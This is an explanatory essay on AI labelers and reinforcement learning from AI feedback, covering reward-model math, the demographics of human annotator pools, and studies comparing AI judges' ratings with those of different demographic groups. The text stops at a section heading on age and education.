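# Whose preferences an AI labeler stands in for

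## AI labelers and the people they replace

An AI labeler, or LLM judge, is a language model that rates or ranks texts in place of a human annotator. Companies that build chatbots have long paid people to read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The companies use these marks to train the chatbot and to check whether a new version is better than the old one. Language models now do much of this marking because they work faster than people and cost far less.

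People disagree about which answer is better, and some of the disagreement correlates with age, race, education, nationality or politics. A model that takes over the annotator's job may judge like some people and not others, and its developers may not know which people.

### Preference labels and reward models

A preference label records which of two or more responses to the same prompt someone judged best. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to tell a landlord that the rent will be late. One response is a short, apologetic note, and the other is a longer letter about tenants' rights. An annotator who picks the note produces a preference label. The label doesn't include the reason for the choice, and any information about the annotator must be stored separately.

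Laboratories collect these labels in different ways. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI showed each labeler between four and nine responses and asked for a ranking. Ranking nine responses produces labels for as many as 36 pairs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two responses at every turn, and the workers picked the more helpful one. In separate "red teaming" sessions, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. Both teams discarded many of the close calls before training. OpenAI dropped ties, and Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

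Nobody can label every response a chatbot will ever produce, so developers train a second model to predict the labels. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that labelers would probably prefer. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the formula, which in simpler notation reads:

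$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1) + \exp(r_2)}$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt, and exp is the exponential function. The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers the first response to the second.

Suppose the reward model gives the apologetic note a score of 1.5 and the letter a score of 0.5. The model then predicts that 73% of labelers would choose the note, because exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(0.5)) is about 0.73. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. During training, the penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice, which is 0.31 if the labeler picked the note and 1.31 if the labeler picked the letter. If 73 of 100 labelers pick the note, the total penalty is smallest when the note scores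 about 1 higher than the letter, so the gap between the scores reflects how the labelers split.

This means one can calculate what happens when the mix of labelers changes. If 80% of older tenants prefer the note and only 30% of younger tenants do, a pool of eight older tenants for every two younger ones chooses the note 70% of the time, which puts the note 0.85 ahead. If the proportions are reversed, the note's share falls to 40%, which puts the letter 0.41 ahead. The result changes because the developer hired a different mix of people, not because anyone changed their mind.

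The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to raise its scores. People no longer judge the responses at this stage, so the training relies on the reward model's estimate of their preferences. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that their reward model's probabilities mostly matched how often crowdworkers chose each response. They added that the scores predict what users will like if the crowdworkers represent those users well.

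### Where the AI labeler enters

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps nearly all of the process used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but an AI provides the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of RLHF, describes this change as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response over another with the probability that an AI does. One then has to ask how good a proxy the AI is for the human.

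The method goes back to late 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution. First they had a model answer provocative prompts, then criticize and rewrite its answers according to a principle, and they trained the model on the rewritten answers. Then they had the new model produce pairs of responses to harmful prompts. They gave each pair to a language model as a multiple-choice question about which response was better according to a principle. Its answers became the preference labels for harmlessness. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, and the reward model was trained on both.

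The list had only about ten principles, which the researchers picked "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way". They said that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the selection in future. To test whether language models could judge harm well, they used 438 comparisons that Anthropic's own researchers had written, and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with those researchers.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI labels and human labels directly, using Google's PaLM 2 models. Their procedure shows what an AI preference label consists of:

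1. The prompt opens with instructions, either a bare question about which response is better or a longer text like the guidelines that human annotators get.
2. Next come the input and the two responses, and the prompt ends with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=".
3. The researchers read off the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as its next token (the next piece of text) and rescale them to add up to one.
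4. They repeat this with the two responses in the opposite order and average the results, because models tend to favor a response for its position.

The outcome is a soft label, for example 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. These numbers express one model's uncertainty. They look like vote shares, but nothing in the procedure ties them to how any group of people would split between the two responses.

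Human evaluators then preferred the summarization system trained on AI labels to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the system trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared the two trained systems directly, they did not prefer either one significantly more often. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of the AI-trained system's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained system. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

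These results are convincing evidence of average quality, but weaker evidence of whose preferences the labels match, because two systems can win equally often and please different people. Lee and colleagues also measured how often the AI labeler picked the same response as the human annotator, but for summarization they kept only the pairs where the annotator had been highly confident. An AI labeler that sided with one group on every disputed pair could still do very well on this test. Lee and colleagues studied true pairwise preferences, the kind used to train models, and treated "human" as a single category.

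AI labelers have since taken on more jobs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length guide to the method, traces how their use spread from labeling preferences to grading other models' answers. More recently, rubric-based rewards have extended training to tasks that have no checkable right answer. Lee and colleagues had already tried a version without a reward model, in which the AI labeler rates each response from 1 to 10 during training. AI labelers can also serve as a safety check by supervising other AI systems. Bai and colleagues gave this as a main reason for their work, but they warned that it might obscure how decisions get made.

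Anthropic still trains its models with a constitution, now a much more developed one. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that it describes in detail the values and behavior Anthropic intends for Claude, and that it has a crucial role in training. Its uses include making synthetic training data and ranking responses, according to Azar's (2026) Bloomberg report, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. The crowdworkers used to do the ranking.

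### Who the human labelers were

AI labels replaced the judgment of a few small groups of contractors, not of people in general, and the laboratories were fairly open about that.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes OpenAI's labelers for an earlier summarization project as coming from a range of backgrounds but "more likely to be White and American". The best-documented pool is the one behind InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with one person (5%) each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Southeast Asians outnumbered white respondents, a very different makeup from the summarization pool two years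 before. About three quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Just over half had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, and another 37% had a master's. In a survey this small, 22% is about four people, so the results are a weak guide to the rest of the pool.

The hiring process also shaped the pool. Two of the screening test's four criteria measured candidates' agreement with OpenAI's researchers, one on flagging sensitive text and the other on ranking responses. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement. The company could not legally select people by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. Even after this filtering, labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had just one contractor label each of most comparisons, so these disagreements seldom appeared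 in the data.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on which people they had hired. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices had gone into training. A separate set of contractors, who had produced no training data, also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. That is some evidence that the model had not learned only the preferences of its 40 labelers. But the new contractors came from the same two vendors, so the test can't show how well the labels match the preferences of people who would never sign up for this work.

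The same paper has a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", which names several groups. The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts used for the rankings, and for much of the project those customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues say they are not claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They also doubt that averaging is always the right way to settle a disagreement, and they suggest that when a text affects a minority group most, that group's labels might deserve more weight.

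Anthropic's pool came from one country and had a smaller core, with roughly 20 people producing about 80% of the data at one stage. Bai, Jones and colleagues recruited workers in the United States through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They also tried international workers but stopped because spot checks suggested lower quality, though they didn't study this systematically. They chose whom to keep by how well the workers wrote and how varied their conversations were, guessing that good writers would be good judges. They largely let workers rely on their own intuition about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers later compared the workers' choices with their own, the two matched about 63% of the time, while chance alone would give 50%.

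*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a red-teaming group of 324 workers, all based in the United States, of whom 115 completed a demographic survey. Of these, 94 described themselves as white, ten as Black, three as Asian and one as Hispanic. Only two were 65 or older. Roughly two thirds had a college degree, about twice the share in the US census. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The researchers did not define "harmful" for the workers, and used their choices between pairs of responses to train the model that scored harmlessness. If the survey respondents were typical of the group, that model learned what counts as harmful largely from a few dozen mostly white, college-educated Americans.

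Google's annotators had similar limits. *LaMDA* (2022), on the company's dialogue model of that name, reports that 116 crowdworkers did the safety annotation, that they may not reflect the user base, and that too many of them were aged 25 to 34.

Later pools look more varied in some ways. *STAR* (2024) describes a red-teaming and annotation project that used 3,236 hours of participants' time. About 24% of its participants were Black, 13% Hispanic and 55% white, a much broader mix than Anthropic's, but all of them lived in the United States, which the researchers attribute to logistics. Feedback from ordinary users can come from more countries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), an essay on whose culture and values the method carries, points out that by January 2024 OpenAI's users in 193 countries could give feedback. The users who do so are still not a representative sample,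 because they choose whether to click a rating button.

None of these pools was a sample of humanity, or even of one country. So when researchers report that an AI labeler agrees with "humans", it helps to know who was in the reference pool, the people whose labels they used for the comparison.

### Four senses of "stands in for"

The claim that an AI labeler stands in for a group of people can mean one of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

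The most modest claim is that the AI's labels resemble those that members of the group would give. One can check this by collecting both sets of labels and comparing them. The claim can be true however the resemblance came about, even if a model matches the views of retired teachers in Ohio by accident.

A model can stand in for people in the sense that it learned from their labels. InstructGPT's reward model stands in for about 40 contractors in this sense, and the evidence is in its training data. But a model trained on people's labels may not share their preferences. OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they did the final evaluations. Because these instructions reversed the labelers' priorities depending on the task, their labels were not simply a record of their own opinions.

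A developer can also tell a model to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree, which is known as persona prompting. The prompt alone doesn't show whether the model's answers match those of the people it describes. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, found that such a prompt can even move a model's ratings away from those of the group it names.

Authorization is the most demanding of the four because it requires the group's agreement. A union negotiator's right to sign for the members comes from the union's authorization, not from sharing their opinions or being able to imitate them. The four or so Filipino contractors at OpenAI were paid for their work, but nobody in the Philippines had appointed them as representatives. Anthropic employees led the writing of Claude's constitution, which also lists several Claude models as authors. Some developers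 have tried drafting constitutions with the public, which comes closer to consent.

Most of the research is about resemblance. That is probably because an outsider can measure it with nothing more than two sets of labels.

### The similarity score

When the members of a group disagree, comparing averages can give a badly wrong picture of how closely an AI labeler resembles them. Occhipinti and colleagues instead compare the whole spread of answers, using a measure from earlier work on opinion surveys. Their data are ratings of single texts on a five-point scale, not pairwise preferences.

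The measure starts from the earth mover's distance. Picture each set of answers as piles of earth on the points of the scale, with one unit of earth in total. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. On a scale with *K* points, one computes it by adding up the gaps between running totals:

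$$\mathrm{EMD} = |M_1 - G_1| + |M_2 - G_2| + \dots + |M_{K-1} - G_{K-1}|$$

Here *M*₁ is the share of the model's answers at the first point of the scale, *M*₂ the share at the first two points together, and so on. *G*₁, *G*₂ and the rest are the same running totals for the group. The largest possible distance is *K* − 1, when all the earth sits at one end in one case and at the opposite end in the other. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from one gives the similarity score:

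$$s = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EMD}}{K-1}$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible mismatch.

Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment whose writer swears and hopes that certain laws about women's bodies get struck down. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive). Two men chose B and two chose C. Among the women, two chose A, one chose C and one chose E. Scoring A to E as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives both groups a mean of 0.375, even though the men's ratings cluster around the lower middle of the scale and the women's range from one end to the other.

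The AI labeler here is Llama 70B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). It acts as a default judge, which means that its prompt names no group or person to represent. It gives the five ratings probabilities of .00, .07, .40, .52 and .01. The running totals are:

| Share of answers up to and including | Men | Women | Default judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
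| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The gaps between the judge and the men are 0, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.01, which add up to 0.97 and give a score of 1 − 0.97/4, or about 0.76. The gaps between the judge and the women are 0.50, 0.43, 0.28 and 0.24, which add up to 1.45 and give a score of about 0.64. The judge's mean rating is 0.62, equally far from both groups' means, so comparing averages would not have shown this difference.

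A score of 0.76 does not indicate even fairly good agreement. The men and women score 0.75 against each other. A judge that gave every rating a probability of 0.2, and so expressed no view, would score 0.78 against the men and 0.85 against the women, better than Llama on both counts. Spread-out answers tend to score well against a spread-out group, even if the judge has no information about that group. To control for this, Occhipinti and colleagues also check how often a model's most likely rating is the group's most common one.

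Eight people can only illustrate the method. If one woman had answered C instead of A, the women's score would also have risen to 0.76 and the difference would have vanished. The full dataset has 43,402 judgments of 7,210 texts, about six per text, so any one group nearly always gives this few answers to any one text, and the evidence has to come from averages over many texts.

Yang applies the same kind of similarity score to reward models by converting the rewards they give the possible answers to a survey question into probabilities. The score would also work for preference labels. With only two options, it equals one minus the difference between the share of the group that prefers one option and the probability the AI labeler gives that option. If 55% of a group prefers the apologetic note to the letter about tenants' rights, and the labeler gives the note a probability of 0.95, the score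 is 0.60. Checking only whether the AI and the group prefer the same option, which is closer to what Lee and colleagues did, would count this as agreement.

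## How much human labels differ from group to group

Which group an AI labeler resembles matters only if groups label responses differently. To find out whether they do, researchers need to know who gave each label. Many public preference datasets leave that out, but a few recent ones include it.

### Offensive comments and polite emails

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 labels from 1,484 people. Pei and Jurgens recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and asked for samples that matched the US population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). In another, 506 people rated the politeness of work emails, also from 1 to 5. People in both tasks rated single texts rather than choosing between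 two responses.

Pei and Jurgens then estimated how far one group's ratings were from another's on the same texts:

| Comparison | Offensiveness (points) | Politeness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black compared with white | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Hispanic compared with white | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Aged 60–64 compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Women compared with men | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| College degree compared with high school | −0.02 | −0.15 |

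These gaps are all less than a third of a point on a five-point scale, and they depend on the task. Education made a difference to politeness ratings but almost none to offensiveness ratings, and the reverse was true of being Hispanic. Black participants and people in their early sixties gave higher numbers on both tasks, even though a high number means more offensive in one and more polite in the other. Part of those gaps may therefore come from how people use a scale rather than what they think of the text. Asking people to choose between two responses avoids this problem, because someone who gives everything a high number still has to pick one.

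The statistics also make the gaps look more certain than they are. Each person gave about 50 ratings, and the analysis has no term for individual raters, so it treats one strict person's 50 ratings much like ratings from 50 different people. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with older offensiveness scores for the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for white participants and about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens concluded that the older scores probably came mostly from white annotators. That may be right, but the number of raters in each group could also explain the gap. Each comment had about nine raters, and in a sample that mirrors the US population, most of them are white and about one is Black. An average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's rating, so it would correlate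 better with almost any other set of scores.

### Safety ratings

*DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues at Google, describes a dataset about the safety of chatbot answers. It contains 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers from twelve combinations of age group and race, and every rater judged every conversation. They later removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most annotation projects. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe".

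About a third of the verdicts were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe". White raters were the most likely to share their racial group's most common verdict, and multiracial raters the least. But on a measure of inter-annotator agreement that corrects for chance, Latine raters agreed with each other the most. The two measures can rank groups differently because members of a group that calls nearly everything safe will often agree by chance.

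The clearest gap was between the raters and Google's own safety experts, who disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. When they disagreed, the expert usually said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". An AI labeler that copied the experts perfectly would therefore contradict the majority of this diverse pool about a third of the time. Whether a developer follows experts or ordinary raters may matter as much as the raters' demographics.

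Some of the disagreement in DICES comes from confusion about the task. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted simple rules to each rater's verdicts and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' verdicts. Some raters said "unsafe" whenever the user had written something harmful, though their instructions were to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of pushing back, which the guidelines didn't clearly allow or forbid.

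Oesterling and colleagues also found group differences that look more like differences in values. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to the wonders of nature. Millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

### Rating several responses to one prompt

The ratings in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) are closer to the labels that train chatbots, because participants rated several responses to the same prompt. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. The British and American samples roughly matched the census. In late 2023, each participant was asked to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something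 controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, and the ranking changed from region to region. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans than overall. One small model, LLaMA 7B, dropped seven places in Asia, and another, Mistral 7B, gained seven in Africa. Some movement would appear even if the regions had identical tastes, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

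In a second experiment, the researchers drew 100 people at random from one group, picked the model those people rated highest, and checked how everyone else had rated it. When only men chose, the US sample as a whole tended to do worse than when a representative sample chose. When only white participants chose, the overall average went up slightly, but non-white participants did worse, a loss that a developer looking only at the average would have missed.

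No model was most people's favorite. Kirk and colleagues calculated that even the most popular model would be an American participant's favorite out of four only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

### Choosing between values

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports the largest survey of this kind. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matching each sample to the national population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, a wedding toast or help talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of them in a local language and picked the best of four responses to each.

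One of the four was the ordinary answer of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. The researchers had the same model write the other three to express different values, and selected them by hand. For 70% of the prompts, these values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll:

- Traditional values stress religion, family ties and respect for authority, while secular-rational values put less weight on these and more on reason and individual choice.
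- Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress tolerance, the environment and having a say in decisions.

Two of the specially written responses were at opposite ends of one dimension, and the third was balanced. On the first dimension, a secular choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, and the participant's score was the average of their choices. Someone who chose two secular responses, one balanced and one traditional would score 0.625. The second dimension worked the same way, with a self-expression choice counting as 1.

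People's scores varied widely within every country, and most were near the balanced middle. Scores were similar across the five countries, although Inglehart and Welzel had found large differences between countries on these dimensions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked similar because the study's prompts were everyday requests, while the World Values Survey covers subjects like God and abortion. For everyday requests such as wedding toasts and travel tips, nationality seems to be a poor guide to whose preferences differ.

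The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had an AI judge score each answer on the same two dimensions. The judge matched the handwritten labels for the survey responses 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly every model scored as secular and self-expressive, and the models' scores matched only 41% of the human scores.

Zhang and colleagues got the 41% by taking the lowest model score on each dimension and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% leaned further toward tradition, security or both than any of the models did. This method can overstate how many people the models match, since someone far more secular than all of them still counts.

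In another way, the comparison is harsh, because the main analysis leaves out every case where a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer. Americans chose that answer 61% of the time, compared with 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. There was a sensible reason to drop these choices, since the ordinary answer usually leaned secular or self-expressive and that side therefore often had two of the four options. But Americans choosing at random would have picked the ordinary answer only 25% of the time. With those choices included, people's scores shift toward self-expression, though a sizable share in every country still falls on the survival side. People clearly vary more than the models do, but it is much less clear how dissatisfied they are with the models' usual answers, at least in the United States.

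### Responses that nobody was offered

A preference label can only record a choice among the responses shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith. If all the responses offer secular comfort, these people will choose for some other reason, perhaps length or warmth, and the reward model will learn that preference instead. An AI labeler instructed to prefer religious comfort can't choose it either if none of the responses offer it.

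Developers usually get candidate responses by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of words. On the everyday prompts, a set of four such responses included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and one with survival values 30% of the time. More randomness didn't reliably raise these rates, because it changes the wording more than the values.

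Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method. They asked one model to write all four responses together and told it that the responses should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of response in the set makes a second of the same kind less likely. It raised the figures to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. Someone with traditional values who labels 1,000 prompts could express them on about 600 instead of 150.

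To test whether this affects training, the researchers had an AI judge label responses to PRISM prompts according to a single value, for example always choosing the more traditional one, and then trained Llama models on the labels. When the candidates came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on the chosen value only about half the time, as expected by chance. With the deliberately varied candidates, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The judge applied the same preference throughout, so the improvement came from the candidates it had to choose from.

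Meta used the method to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. These are true preference labels. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people chose among the same responses, so researchers can see how a population splits on a single choice. In PRISM, each prompt had only one rater. The variety of responses is still limited because a language model writes them, and a value that never appears in the responses can't appear in the labels.

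### Small effects on individuals, real gaps between groups

Even where groups differ, a person's group is a poor predictor of how they will label a given text. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, studied nearly 7,000 English and Spanish tweets. Six people had labeled each tweet as sexist or not. A statistical model that used only the annotators' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region got 49% of the labels right, about as good as a coin toss. A model that also accounted for the individual tweet and annotator got 74% right.

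The abstract gives a different figure, that demographics explain 8% of the variance in the labels, but this is a mistake. The model's variance estimates are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual annotators and 0.30 for language. Models of this type also assign a fixed 3.29 (π²/3) to random variation, whatever the data, which brings the total to 42.85. The 8% is this random part (3.29 is 7.7% of the total), and demographics enter the model elsewhere. Later in the paper, Mohammadi and colleagues describe the 8% more carefully as demographics plus "residual error". The 5.54 for annotators is more useful. It is 13% of the total and remains after the model adjusts for demographics, so people with the same demographic profile still label quite differently.

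In the same study, the odds that Latino annotators would call a tweet sexist were about half those of white annotators. People with only a high school education were also less likely to do so than people with a bachelor's degree. Men and women did not differ significantly.

It may seem strange that a group can barely predict its members' labels and still differ from other groups in a way that matters. Take the late-rent example from the previous section. Suppose that 55% of older tenants prefer the apologetic note and 45% of younger tenants do, with equal numbers of each. Someone who knows a tenant's age can guess that tenant's choice correctly 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Each group's share is 0.05 away from the overall share of 0.5, so age explains this fraction of the variance:

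$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.5 \times (1 - 0.5)} = 0.01$$

Age explains 1% of the variance, yet most older tenants prefer the note and most younger tenants prefer the letter about tenants' rights. A reward model trained on one group's labels would score that group's preferred response 0.20 higher than the other, so the choice of labelers can determine which answer the chatbot learns to give.

The choice of group changes which option wins only when opinion is closely divided. If 80% of one group and 70% of the other preferred the note, the note would win whichever group did the labeling, even though the groups would still differ by 10 percentage points.

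Small gaps between groups are also hard to detect with few people. With 1,000 tenants from each group, the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about four points. With 20 from each (40 in total, roughly the size of the labeler pool behind InstructGPT), the margin is about 31 points, too large to detect the gap reliably.

### Labels that may not be preferences

All of these comparisons assume that a label reflects what the annotator prefers. Drawing on decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often doesn't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later, apparently because they had no opinion but answered anyway. Other people form a view on the spot, from whatever the question brings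 to mind. Still others have a settled view but interpret the question differently. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting.

The same person can rate the same content very differently. One PRISM participant said "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request reworded. Ratings were usually steadier. When two PluriHarms prompts meant the same thing, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

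Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, which changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were just random noise, it would not shift ratings in one direction.

Strict annotators may look consistent partly because of how the researchers measured consistency, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators would also remove people who sincerely find fewer things harmful, and some verdicts would change because those people's views were missing. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

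The evidence also comes from ratings rather than choices between two responses. PRISM participants rated each greeting alongside replies from other models, so the same greeting may have looked better or worse depending on the replies shown with it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons probably do rest on stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one.

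Unsettled labels do not explain the gaps between groups well. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Random answers that are equally common in every group pull the groups' averages closer together, so the groups' settled preferences may differ more than their labels do.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks. They also argue that better statistical models of noise wouldn't solve the problem, because an answer with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from an opinion that depends on wording.

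Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) had already taken nearly the opposite position in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (*Selbstzweck* means "an end in itself"). They argue that developers discard too much disagreement, and that datasets should preserve it because it reflects the variety of human values. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and annotation error explained less than a quarter of those cases. This doesn't refute Ghafouri and colleagues, since a labeler with no opinion can follow the instructions without error. But it does make filtering riskier, because a developer who discards unusual labels as noise may be discarding a minority's real preferences.

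Asking the same person the same question twice would help show whether an unusual answer is a real preference or a mistake, because someone who gives it both times probably means it. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, labelers for the more widely used preference datasets are almost never asked the same question twice.

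## AI labels with no group specified, compared with annotators of known background

Groups of people rate texts somewhat differently, so an AI labeler can resemble some groups more than others even if its prompt doesn't name any of them. Several research teams have tested this by giving AI labelers no group to represent and comparing their ratings with those of people whose gender, race, age and education were recorded. Some teams found that the labelers match white annotators best, while others found that any tilt toward one group is tiny or changes with the dataset. All of them compared ratings of single texts, such as how offensive a comment is, rather than choices between two responses.

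### White and Black annotators

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4 with annotators of known background. The researchers recruited volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. In one task, 612 volunteers judged the social acceptability of 300 actions, such as telling a woman what to do. The researchers averaged each group's ratings of each action and correlated the averages with GPT-4's answers. The correlation was 0.70 for white volunteers, 0.63 for Asian, 0.57 for Black and 0.54 for Latino volunteers.

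*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, first posted in 2023) tested nine models on POPQUORN, an American dataset of offensiveness and politeness ratings. On both tasks, most of the models gave labels closer to those of white participants.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, used the same dataset with two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude. For each text they measured how many points separated the model's rating from each annotator's, on the five-point scale. Their statistical model has a term for every annotator and every text, so one unusually strict person is less likely to look like a group difference. The table shows how much further the models were from one group than from another:

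| Extra distance (points) | GPT-4o, offensiveness | Claude, offensiveness | GPT-4o, politeness | Claude, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black compared with white | +0.22 | +0.19 | +0.14 | +0.15 |
| Asian compared with white | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Hispanic compared with white | −0.11 | −0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Women compared with men | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Only the differences in the first row are statistically significant. Both models were further from Black annotators on both tasks, and neither was clearly closer to men or to women.

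Occhipinti and colleagues extended the comparison to 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to predict text, and twelve were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow instructions. Besides offensiveness and politeness, the models rated how intimate tweets were. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the distribution of ratings in each group, using the similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. On average, scores were higher for white annotators than for Black annotators, by 0.047 for instruction-tuned models and 0.089 for base models. The gaps between men and women were below 0.01.

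### Age and education

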